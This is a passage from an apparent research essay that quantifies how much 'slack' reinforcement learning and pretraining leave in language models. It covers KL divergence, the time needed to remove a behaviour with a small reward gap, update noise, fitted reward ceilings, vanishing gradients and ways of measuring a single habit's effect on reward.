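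The formula depends on n but not on the size of any reward. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so choosing the best of 16 moves the policy equally far whether their rewards differ by a thousandth of a point or by a hundred points.

The divergence can also be averaged over the starting policy's outputs instead. This gives KL(π_0 ‖ π), which is large when training has made formerly common outputs rare. For best-of-16, the bound in this direction is 12.2 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues used this direction to compare RL with SFT across dozens of models trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. RL reached a given accuracy with a smaller divergence than SFT. In a toy experiment with images of digits, the divergence predicted how much of an earlier task the model forgot (R² = 0.96) much better than three measures of weight change did (0.34 to 0.58). For language models, the divergence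 had a lower R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports smaller divergences after RL, but a correlation with forgetting of only 0.52.

This is decent evidence that KL tracks the side effects of training better than weight distance does. But KL does not reliably track slack, and a theorem in the same work explains why. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting one among all those that earn the full reward every time. That policy forgoes no reward, even though it has moved as little as it could while still earning full reward.

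If the model can represent any policy, the closest perfect policy is the starting policy with its failures removed. Its divergence from the starting policy, KL(π ‖ π_0), is ln(1/p), where p is the starting success rate. A model that starts at 90% can reach perfect reward with a divergence of 0.11 nats, while starting at 10% requires a divergence of at least 2.3 nats. Both models end with no slack on these tasks, although the second has moved more than twenty times as far.

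### How long does training take to remove a worse behaviour?

Suppose that a model has two ways of doing a task and that the better one earns Δ more reward on average. Give each a logit, a score that determines its probability through the softmax function:

w = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)),

where w is the probability of the better behaviour. The log-odds of the better behaviour, ln(w/(1 − w)), are then z₁ − z₂.

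The gradient of expected reward with respect to a logit is the probability of that behaviour times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Barzdukas and colleagues derive this for any number of behaviours and prove that those with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. With two, the better behaviour is (1 − w)Δ above the average and the worse one is wΔ below it. Writing s for learning rate times steps, and assuming small steps,

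dz₁/ds = w(1 − w)Δ and dz₂/ds = −w(1 − w)Δ.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the speed at which the log-odds rise:

d(log-odds)/ds = 2w(1 − w)Δ.

When the two behaviours are equally common, the speed is Δ/2. When the worse one is down to 1%, it is only about 0.02Δ, because the model now produces that behaviour too rarely for its lower reward to have much effect. Adding up the time needed to go from log-odds a to log-odds b gives

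s = [F(b) − F(a)] / (2Δ), with F(x) = e^x − e^(−x) + 2x.

Cutting the worse behaviour from 50% to 1% means raising the log-odds of the better behaviour from 0 to ln 99, or about 4.6. This takes s ≈ 54/Δ, where s is the learning rate times the number of steps and Δ is the gap. A gap of 0.2 requires an s of about 270, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 5,410.

The natural gradient rescales each update according to how much it changes the output probabilities. If we use it here and keep everything else the same, the rescaling removes the slowdown, and the log-odds rise at a constant rate Δ. Going from 50% to 1% then takes (ln 99)/Δ units, which is 23 for a gap of 0.2 and 460 for a gap of 0.01.

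| Fall in the worse behaviour's share | Reward gap Δ | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 1% | 0.2 | 270 | 23 |
| 50% to 1% | 0.01 | 5,410 | 460 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 0.2 | 2,260 | 12 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 0.01 | 45,200 | 231 |

With 460 units of updating, the natural gradient removes a gap of 0.01, while the ordinary gradient removes only gaps of about 0.12 or more. So to predict which behaviours survive, we need to know how the updates change probabilities, as well as the amount of updating and the behaviours' exact rewards.

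KL does no better here, because it reflects that the worse behaviour went away but not how small a disadvantage was enough to remove it. Whenever that behaviour falls from 50% to 1%, KL(π ‖ π_0) is 0.64 nats, regardless of the reward gap or which gradient caused the fall.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which changes the calculation again. If each behaviour always earned the same reward, that standard deviation would be Δ√(w(1 − w)) in a large group, and Δ would cancel out. Removal would then take about 10 units whether the gap was 0.01 or 0.2. Usually rewards also vary for other reasons. If that other variation has a standard deviation σ much larger than Δ, removal takes about 54σ/Δ units, so the speed depends on the gap relative to the other variation.

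### The smallest reward gap that a run would remove

We can turn the calculation round. Instead of asking how long training takes to remove a given gap, fix the length of the run and ask for the smallest gap it would remove:

Δ_min = C / (ηT).

For a fall from 50% to 1%, C is 54 with the ordinary gradient and 4.6 with the natural gradient. A larger Δ_min means more slack. This candidate measure is derived from a two-behaviour model and is not established, but it has some advantages over counting updates.

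It is in units of reward, so we can compare it directly with the disadvantage that someone claims a kind of model has. It also combines the two differences between Carlsmith's firms, the size of the shortfall and how many times the firm acts on it. And it handles ties correctly, because the gap between the coin-seeker and the gold-seeker is zero in rooms with only coins, while Δ_min stays above zero in any finite run.

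Anyone who reports the measure has to state the starting and final shares, because they affect it greatly. For a fall from 50% to 0.1%, C rises to 506 with the ordinary gradient and 6.9 with the natural one. The formula also applies to a better behaviour that starts out rare. Raising it from 1% to 50% takes as long as cutting the worse behaviour from 50% to 1%. If its starting share is zero, it never reaches 50%, which agrees with Turner's point about exploration.

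The formula is hard to apply to a real model because its learning rate is for the logits, while developers set one for the weights. An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how different these rates are. They fine-tuned a small model to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. They then ran RL on A-questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Alice earned about 0.6 more reward per question than Bob, and by the end of 500 steps the model almost never answered as Bob.

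The learning rate η was 0.000005, so ηT was 0.0025. With C = 54, the formula puts the smallest removable gap above 21,000, but no gap in this experiment could exceed 1. The formula fails because each step changed a great many weights at once, which together shifted the model's preference for Alice by much more than η.

A developer could find the missing scale by planting a behaviour with a known reward gap in a test run and timing how long it takes to disappear. Suppose Bob's share had fallen from 50% to 1% in the first 100 steps. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the gap, the full 500 steps would have been just enough to produce the same drop in a behaviour with a gap of 0.12.

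The estimate would apply only to behaviours that training can suppress as easily as the planted one. Switching from Bob to Alice mostly requires changing one token, the name, while a habit of reasoning may involve thousands of tokens and share weights with skills that earn reward. Estimating Δ_min from a planted behaviour would probably give too low a value for such a habit.

### Noise in the updates

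All this assumes that training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. In practice it estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and when Δ is small the error in the estimate can be much larger than the effect of Δ.

In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Roberts and Tedrake define the signal-to-noise ratio of an update as the average squared size of its component along the true gradient, divided by the average squared size of its component at right angles to the gradient. The algorithm they analyse shifts all N weights at random and measures the change in performance. Its ratio is 3/(N − 1) if the measurements are exact and falls towards 1/(N − 1), the value for a random walk, as they get noisier. Language model RL samples different tokens rather than different weights, so these formulas don't apply to it directly.

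With only two behaviours there are no sideways directions, and a simpler ratio will do: the average change in the log-odds divided by its standard deviation. If the baseline is the average reward and Δ is small compared with σ, the standard deviation of reward, then m independent rollouts have a ratio of about

√m × √(w(1 − w)) × Δ/σ.

If rewards are right-or-wrong and the success rate is near 50%, σ is about 0.5. With two equally common behaviours, the signal-to-noise ratio is then Δ√m. The signal equals the noise after 25 rollouts if the gap Δ is 0.2, and after 10,000 if it is 0.01. When the worse behaviour appears in only 1% of rollouts, both counts are about 25 times higher.

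With 256 rollouts per step, as in the Alice and Bob experiment, a gap of 0.2 would move the log-odds in the right direction on nearly every step. With a gap of 0.01, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0.16, and about 44% of steps would move the log-odds in the wrong direction. Over many steps the noise partly cancels while the signal accumulates, so even a small gap can move the log-odds in the right direction overall.

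Counting information also shows the difficulty. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, however long the rollout, and little of that bit is about any particular habit. If two equally common behaviours succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the reward gives about 0.03 bits about which one the model used. If they succeed 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, it gives 0.00007 bits. Pretraining computes a loss for every token, so it gets much more feedback from the same length of text, although most of that is also irrelevant to any one habit.

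The number of rollouts training needs depends on how a habit's effect is spread across tasks, as well as on the average gap. If a habit lowers reward by 0.001 on every task, its signal equals the noise after about a million rollouts. If it lowers reward by 0.2 on one task in 200, the average loss is the same, but the signal equals the noise after 25 rollouts on the affected tasks, or about 5,000 in total. The smaller figure assumes that training can change the model's behaviour on those tasks without changing it elsewhere.

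Noise can also send training in the wrong direction for a long time. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues studied the gradient bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options with random rewards and updates a softmax policy after each choice. For two options and rewards between −1 and 1, they found a learning-rate threshold at about Δ, the difference between the options' mean rewards. Below it, regret (the expected reward lost by choosing the worse option) grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but above it, regret on some problems grows much faster, as a power of the number of steps.

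This happens because some runs fail. Suppose the better option has a few unlucky results early on. A high learning rate then sharply lowers its probability, so the learner rarely tries it and rarely receives the rewards that would correct the mistake. Earlier work proved that the learner eventually reaches the best option at any constant learning rate, but this may take far longer than the run lasts.

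Because of the threshold, removal at small gaps takes more steps than the noise-free calculation suggests. If η can be no larger than about Δ, and removal takes ηT = 54/Δ, then T has to be at least 54/Δ². With one rollout per step, that is about 1,350 steps for a gap of 0.2 and 541,000 for a gap of 0.01. Language model training averages over hundreds of rollouts per step, which reduces the noise and should allow a higher learning rate. But the model also chooses among far more than two outputs, and Baudry and colleagues show that the learning rate has to fall in proportion to the number of options.

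Developers rarely know Δ in advance, so they usually can't use it to set the learning rate. When Δ is unknown and there are two options, Baudry and colleagues suggest η = √(ln T / T). With 128,000 single-rollout steps, this gives a learning rate of about 0.0096 and a smallest removable gap, Δ_min, of about 0.044 for a fall from 50% to 1%. Halving Δ_min takes roughly four times as much training, with 512,000 steps bringing it down to about 0.021.

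## How far was training from the point where reward stops rising?

Counting updates tells us how much training a model has had. Distance from convergence measures what further training would add:

distance from convergence = J(π_∞) − J(π_T),

where π_T is the policy at the end of the run and π_∞ is the policy that the procedure would approach with unlimited steps. If a developer stops early, the model may keep low-reward behaviour that a longer run would have removed, and a large distance would be a sign of that kind of slack.

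Nobody observes π_∞, so people who call a run "converged" rely on indirect signs. They may mean that the gradient is small, that the reward curve is flat, or that reward is close to a ceiling estimated from the curve. A run can meet one of these criteria but not another.

### Small gradients and flat curves

In the model of two behaviours, the gradient for the better behaviour's logit is w(1 − w)Δ, where w is that behaviour's share and Δ is the reward gap. If Δ is 0.2, the gradient is about 0.002 both when w is 99% and when it is 1%. Training has 0.002 of reward left to gain at 99% and 0.198 at 1%. Noise can keep a developer's estimate of the gradient large when the true gradient is tiny.

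The reward curve is easier to observe, but how flat it looks depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose each doubling of the number of steps adds two percentage points. The run gains about 0.3 points between steps 1,000 and 1,100, which evaluation noise could easily hide, but it gains six points between steps 1,000 and 8,000.

A curve can also be flat because learning has barely begun. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied RL on small language models that play chess. They point out that if reward follows an S-shaped curve from a starting level R_0 to a ceiling A, its slope against the logarithm of compute is proportional to

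(R − R_0)(A − R).

The slope is therefore the same after 10% of the total gain as after 90%. If the total gain is 30 points, a run at 10% has 27 points left to gain and a run at 90% has three. The run that resumed improving after researchers restarted it had also seemed to plateau before the restart.

### Fitting a ceiling to an RL run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the reward of an RL run as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of its compute C:

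R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

After using compute C, the run has made a share 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) of its attainable gain in reward. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply reward rises.

Suppose the model that passes the tests on 60% of its programming tasks started RL at 36%, with a ceiling of 66% and B = 1. At four times C_mid, it has made 1/(1 + 1/4) = 80% of its attainable gain, so its pass rate is 60%, six points below the ceiling. Doubling the compute would raise the share to 1/(1 + 1/8) = 89% and the pass rate to 62.7%. Reaching 99% of the gain would take 99 times C_mid. With B = 2, the run would already have made 94% of its gain at four times C_mid, rather than 80%.

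Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems. They held 1,000 of about 53,000 problems out of training, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each held-out problem 16 times. The average success rate is the R in the formula. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because early training often departs from the sigmoid. They paired each ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the curve with the smallest squared error.

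The last column of this table applies their formula to the fitted values.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A | Share of gain after 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 97% |
| Longer rollouts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 90% |

After 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has almost reached the point where reward stops rising, while the larger-batch run still has a third of its gain to come. This is partly because the larger-batch run's reward levels off at a higher value.

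The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first part of a run and comparing the extrapolation with the rest. Their longest run, with the larger batches, took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the second half. This is good evidence that the sigmoid describes late training well, but weaker evidence that we can find a ceiling from early training, because the fitted values imply that the run had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours.

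At 100,000 hours, training had achieved 98% of the total gain. That total was at most 64.5 points, so at most 1.5 points remained. Three repeats of the standard recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points, and the researchers recommend allowing a margin of two points. The gain remaining at the end of their longest run was therefore smaller than the uncertainty in its ceiling.

These success rates are measured on held-out problems, whereas slack concerns reward on the training tasks. The two can diverge when a run trains on the same problems several times. Success on outside benchmarks can also differ from success on held-out problems. With small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw benchmark scores stagnate while success on the held-out problems kept rising.

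### Can a short run reveal its ceiling?

Researchers usually fit pretraining curves with a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 1.0, compared with 0.645 for the sigmoid. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the remaining gain is therefore at most 4.5 points under the sigmoid and at least 35 under the power law. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The rest of the run showed that the sigmoid was right, but a developer who stopped at 50,000 GPU-hours would have to choose between the two formulas without that evidence.

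Most runs stop at an earlier point on the curve, where the problem is worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to saturate. They ran RL on four sizes of chess model, and only the smallest, with 20 million weights, had enough data to determine the sigmoid. For their main analysis, they used a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The line describes the rate of improvement over the observed range but has no ceiling, so it can't show how far a run was from convergence. The curve Meta reported for Muse Spark has the same limitation.

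Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with the straight line on two RL runs of Qwen3-14B-Base. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, where the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. After step 200, the run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off on several benchmarks, as the sigmoid predicts.

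The unit of compute can affect the estimated ceiling as much as the formula does. At step 200, the model trained on both subjects solved 36.7% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. From the same scores, Cheng and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps, so the estimated room for improvement was either 11.8 points or 1.3. Changing the unit changes the shape of the curve because rollouts grew longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours. On the 2024 AIME problems, the two ceilings were closer, at 46.6% and 45.8%, but the model had already scored 46.2%, slightly above the lower one.

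Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a sigmoid that fits the observed rewards very well can still give the wrong ceiling. In a simplified model where RL shifts probability between reasoning strategies, they prove that a sigmoid closely approximates the reward curve over a limited stretch of training. The proof does not require the sigmoid's upper level to equal the reward that the policy eventually approaches, and they note that the two may differ.

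### Why pretraining stops before the loss does

In pretraining, a common formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens is

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Training the same model on more fresh text reduces only the third term, b/D^β, so that term is the pretraining version of distance from convergence.

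A developer who wants the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute will stop while the data term is still large. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The best compromise is where moving a little compute from data to size, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β.

The data term is then α/β times the size term. Shen and colleagues cite exponents of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β in language modelling, which makes the ratio 1.2. Limited data would therefore account for about 55% of the reducible loss when a compute-efficient run stops. More text would still reduce the loss, but halving the data term would take about 12 times as many tokens, and a larger model would be a better use of that compute. This is one way to explain Turner's remark that developers often stop training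 because further steps are a poor use of computing power.

The result depends on the data. For their chess models, Shen and colleagues estimated α at 0.40 and β at 0.68. With these values, about 37% of a compute-efficient chess model's reducible loss at the end of training would be due to limited data, and training on 2.8 times as many tokens would halve that part.

These figures do not show whether Carlsmith is right to guess that pretraining has less slack than RL. The 55% cannot be compared directly with the 2% that remained in the longest RL run of Khatri and colleagues, because the RL figure is a share of all the improvement since the start of RL and the pretraining figure is a share of the loss still above E. Measured from the start of training, pretraining looks nearly finished too. The chess models choose among 81 tokens, so random guessing has a loss of ln 81, or 4.39, and the estimate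 of E is 0.41. A model with a loss of 0.6 has therefore covered 95% of the distance from random guessing to E.

### What survives a run that has converged

Reward is averaged over everything the model does, so it can be close to its ceiling while a habit that lowers it only slightly remains common. Suppose a model has two independent habits, each present in half its rollouts. One lowers reward by 0.2 and the other by 0.01. With the ordinary gradient, 270 units of updating (learning rate times steps) reduce the habit with the larger effect from 50% of rollouts to 1%, but the one with the smaller effect only to 23%. At this point, the run has made 96% of the gain available from dropping both habits. The remaining gain is less than 0.005 of reward, so the reward curve would appear to have reached a plateau.

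A run can also reach its ceiling and still earn much less reward than the model could, because each recipe has its own ceiling. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues switched the calculations in the model's final layer to more precise 32-bit numbers, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Without the change, a fully converged run would have ended 0.09 below what the same model could reach on the same problems. With some algorithms, the ceiling also depended on how much the algorithm allowed one update to raise the probability of an output.

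It is hard to say in general which choices move the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues removed the 32-bit calculations from their finished recipe, the ceiling for the eight-billion-weight model hardly changed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), which treats the sigmoid as "a reading device rather than a universal law", lists numerical precision among the choices that mainly affect the speed of training, and training data, grader quality and model architecture among those that can move the ceiling. Its view of precision agrees with the results for the finished recipe but not with the nine-point rise in the simpler one.

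The ceiling also depends on the training before RL. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) models the ceiling as a function of the compute spent on supervised fine-tuning. In the chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss reached higher reward at the same RL compute, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute grew.

With some recipes, reward never levels off at a stable maximum. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with a recipe based on DeepSeek's, and training became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more rollouts were cut off at the length limit. Runs with this problem typically got worse and did not recover without intervention. Further training would lower the reward of such a run.

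### Tasks on which every rollout earns the same reward

Training can also stall on particular tasks while it continues on others. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a single input x,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ(x) × σ(x)^(2/3),

where V(x) is the expected reward on that input, σ(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards the model earns there, L is the length of the output, and γ(x) is a bound on how strongly the model's logits respond to its weights. If rewards on the input barely vary, the gradient is close to zero. The best attainable reward does not appear in the formula, so this holds however far the model is from it.

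With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.01 for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. The theorem's upper limit on the gradient is about 14 times lower for the harder problem, but the actual gradient can fall much more. In the model of two behaviours, it falls by a factor of 2,500.

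Razin and colleagues expect such inputs to be common when developers try to reverse an existing behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model responds to some kind of question with the same bad habit nearly every time. The wording may vary, but all the likely answers earn about the same low reward, so an update has nothing better to reinforce. The habit can therefore survive because nearly every answer shares it, even if a different answer would earn much more reward. From that gap in reward alone, one would expect training to remove the habit quickly.

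The Adam optimizer does not solve the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so an input whose rewards barely vary still contributes very little compared with the others. PPO has the same weakness because the same bound applies at the start of each of its iterations.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from 2019 and 2020. Three of the datasets had many inputs with low rewards that barely varied, and RL improved the rewards on these inputs less than on others. Raising the learning rate or making the sampling more random did not fix this adequately. Supervised fine-tuning before RL worked better, because it trains the model on a given answer even if the model would not have sampled it. For some datasets, RL after fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning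 on all of them.

GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of 16 will succeed 44% of the time. Khatri and colleagues leave groups with identical rewards out when they average the loss over a batch, and found that this raised the ceiling. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, also replaces them with new problems until the batch is full. Both methods make better use of problems with mixed results, but they give the model no information about the problems it always fails.

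For those problems, training needs rollouts that earn different rewards. One way to get them is to give partial credit. Cheng and colleagues rewarded programs for the fraction of ten tests they passed, so a program that passed four earned more than one that passed none. Another way is to give the model part of the answer, as Cai and colleagues did with solutions written by a stronger model.

The chess experiments suggest that RL can sometimes make progress without either kind of help. Shen and colleagues gave no reward for a puzzle if the model made any wrong move. On hard puzzles, RL still raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Updates from other puzzles may have contributed, since all puzzles share the same weights. The theorem of Razin and colleagues doesn't cover those updates, only the gradient from the input itself. RL also raised the probability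 of wrong moves that the model already preferred on hard puzzles.

Developers may also stop training on problems that the model nearly always solves. The recipe of Khatri and colleagues permanently removes any problem once the model's success rate on it reaches 90%. This raised the reward ceiling, because the compute went to problems that still produced useful updates. But training then no longer acts directly on the model's remaining failures on the removed problems. Suppose a habit spoils one attempt in 20 on these easy problems, which lowers reward on them by five points. Once they are removed, training can correct the habit only if it also affects reward on harder problems.

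## How much does reward change when one behaviour changes?

A habit that spoils one attempt in 20 on easy problems barely shows in a reward curve. Behaviour sensitivity measures the habit directly. For a behaviour b,

behaviour sensitivity = J(π without b) − J(π with b),

where the two policies are the same except that one never shows b and the other shows it at every opportunity. The result is the reward gap Δ for that behaviour, and it is positive when the behaviour costs reward. In the rooms with only coins, the habit of chasing red things costs the coin-seeker two points. Replacing the goal of gold coins with the goal of gold objects costs nothing, which is the right answer for a tie.

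In pretraining, the corresponding quantity is the loss with the behaviour minus the loss without it. We can calculate it exactly for a given text, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in that text. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on the word "goblin" at every position in a text that never mentions goblins. The probability of each actual token falls to 99% of what it would otherwise be, so the loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. If the model does this at only one position in a thousand, the average loss rises by about 0.00001 per token.

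### What has to stay fixed?

The hard part of the definition is the requirement that nothing else changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, formalise it for reward models, the models that score responses during training. They define the effect of an attribute as

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where X is a prompt and Y(1) and Y(0) are two responses that differ only in whether they have the attribute. Ordinary data contain no such pairs, since each response either has the attribute or lacks it.

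We also have to decide whether to fix the rest of the output or the rest of the policy. When Zhang and colleagues forced a base model to begin with "Alright", it solved more problems, and its score rose by 3.2 points. This fixes the rest of the policy, because the model still has the same probabilities for each next token given the text so far, even though that text now starts differently. Pasting the word onto finished solutions would instead fix the rest of the output, so the answers and their rewards would stay the same.

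To measure slack, it is usually better to hold the policy fixed, because training rewards complete rollouts and so acts on everything a habit leads to. Holding the output fixed helps show whether a grader rewards the habit itself.

The average also depends on where the behaviour occurs. Suppose a coding model rechecks its work only on hard problems, where rechecking helps. Removing the habit there would lower reward, while adding it on easy problems might only waste tokens. Reber and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect among responses that have an attribute from the effect among those that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. To judge whether training will remove an existing habit, we need to know its effect in the rollouts where it now appears.

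### How hard does training push on a behaviour?

The reward gap compares always showing a habit with never showing it. Training responds to the rollouts that the model currently produces, so the pressure on the habit also depends on its frequency. Let B be 1 for a rollout with the habit and 0 for one without, let p be the habit's frequency, and let m be the average reward without it. The average reward with it is m − Δ, so

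Cov(B, R) = E[BR] − E[B]E[R] = p(m − Δ) − p(m − pΔ) = −p(1 − p)Δ.

The minus sign means that training makes the habit less common. If the habit appears in 10% of rollouts and lowers reward by 0.02, the size of the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0018. With the same reduction in reward, it would be 0.005 for a habit in half of the rollouts and 0.00002 for a habit in one rollout in a thousand.

A rare habit that lowers reward a lot when it occurs can therefore be under less pressure than a common habit that lowers it slightly. The covariance is 0.0002 for a gap of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.1%, but 0.0009 for a gap of 0.01 and a frequency of 10%. The covariance is also the slope of expected reward against the habit's log-odds, which is why removal slows down as a habit becomes rare.

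*HarnessMDP* (2026) shows a more general identity: giving each rollout a weight w shifts the average of any feature by the covariance of w with that feature, divided by the average weight. The paper's method for training an AI agent's controller on recorded runs relies on this identity. Suppose a developer keeps only the successful rollouts and trains the model to imitate them. If 60% succeed and the habit's covariance with success is −0.0018, the habit's frequency among the remaining rollouts falls by 0.0018/0.6, or 0.003, from 10% to 9.7%.

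It is less clear whether covariances predict what happens in real RL runs. Researchers have mostly tested them on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. In theory, the change in entropy from one update depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage (how far the reward exceeded the baseline). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations and suggests that the optimizer is the cause, since the theory assumes plain gradient steps. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a much better fit. The covariance correctly predicted the direction of 42 of 44 changes in entropy between saved copies of a model, with a median error of 12.7%.

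The values behind the average may also be very uneven. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports that a small fraction of tokens accounted for most of the covariance in 50 steps of GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights. None of these experiments tracked how often a particular habit occurred, so they support the use of covariances in general more than they support the formula p(1 − p)Δ.

### Comparing rollouts with and without the behaviour

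The easiest way to estimate Δ is to use existing rollouts. A developer labels each one for the behaviour, then takes the difference in average reward between rollouts that show it and rollouts that don't. The result can be badly wrong if the model shows the behaviour more often on hard tasks.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 20%. The model rambles in 10% of its rollouts on easy tasks and 50% of those on hard tasks, and rambling has no effect on success. Rollouts with rambling then succeed 30% of the time and those without it 59% of the time, a gap of 29 points that arises only because the model rambles more often on hard tasks.

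Comparing rollouts on the same task removes this error. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this for ten reasoning models, each of which made 16 attempts at each of 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions. For every attempt, they subtracted the question's average from both the measured behaviour and the score, then correlated the differences. They dropped questions on which all attempts succeeded or all failed.

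For most of the models, shorter reasoning correlated with higher accuracy on the same question, and so did spending a smaller share of the reasoning on reviewing earlier steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where more review correlated with higher accuracy. The most consistent predictor was the fraction of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning. A lower fraction correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both kinds of question.

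Attempts at the same question can still differ in other ways. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it is struggling, so length could be a symptom of failure. Feng and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per problem and selected the one with the smallest fraction of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on the 2025 AIME. This shows that the fraction is a useful predictor of correctness, but a symptom of failure could also predict it. They also removed the failed branches from incorrect reasoning and let the model continue, and accuracy rose substantially. Editing is a better test of cause than selection, provided that the comparison is with a fresh continuation of the unedited reasoning, because some failed attempts would succeed on a second try anyway.

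Developers can also use the randomness of sampling to avoid confounding. Once the text so far is fixed, only chance determines which token the model picks next. A developer can stop a rollout where the habit might begin, continue it many times, and compare the average reward of the continuations that start the habit with that of the continuations that don't. Earlier mistakes can't explain the difference, because all the continuations start from the same text.

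The confounded comparison can still help predict how training will change a habit's frequency. If a developer trains on successful rollouts, a harmless habit that accompanies early mistakes will become rarer along with those mistakes. The habit's covariance with reward on each task predicts this shift, whatever its cause. Behaviour sensitivity is zero for such a habit, so its decline doesn't show that training can detect and remove habits of its kind.

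### How many rollouts does a comparison need?

Even without confounding, small gaps are expensive to detect. A common standard is an 80% chance of finding a real gap (the test's power) with a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. With equal numbers of rollouts in the two groups, or arms, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

rollouts, where σ² is the variance of the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward with a success rate near 50%, σ² is 0.25 and n is about 3.92/Δ². A gap of five percentage points takes about 1,570 rollouts per arm, a gap of one point about 39,200, and a gap of a tenth of a point about 3.9 million.

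By this formula, the 4,800 mathematics attempts that Feng and colleagues collected for each model would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about four points if half of them showed the behaviour. An uneven split needs more rollouts. A developer who can produce the behaviour at will, and so can split the rollouts evenly, needs about 19,600 in total to detect a gap of two points. If the behaviour instead appears by itself in 10% of rollouts, the developer needs about 54,500.

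Using the same tasks in both arms reduces the number of rollouts needed, because differences between tasks no longer add noise to the comparison. If the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, the variance within a task is 0.09, compared with 0.25 when all tasks are pooled. Detecting a one-point gap then takes about 14,100 rollouts per arm.

We can learn little about what training can do from a study with no significant result. Training adds up weak signals over the whole run, so it may remove a behaviour that lowers reward by too little for a study of ordinary size to detect.

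### Inducing or suppressing the behaviour

A more direct approach is to change the behaviour and measure how reward changes. For a reward model that scores text, the simplest way is to edit the text. Reber and colleagues instruct a language model to rewrite each response, reversing one attribute and changing nothing else. The language model makes other changes anyway. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors.

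Their remedy is to rewrite the first rewrite and compare the two. Suppose a rambling response with typing errors scores 1.0, removing the rambling adds 0.3, and correcting the errors adds 0.2. The first rewrite does both and scores 1.5, so rambling appears to lower the score by 0.5. The second rewrite restores the rambling but leaves the errors corrected, so it scores 1.2. The two rewrites differ by 0.3, which is how much the rambling actually lowers the score.

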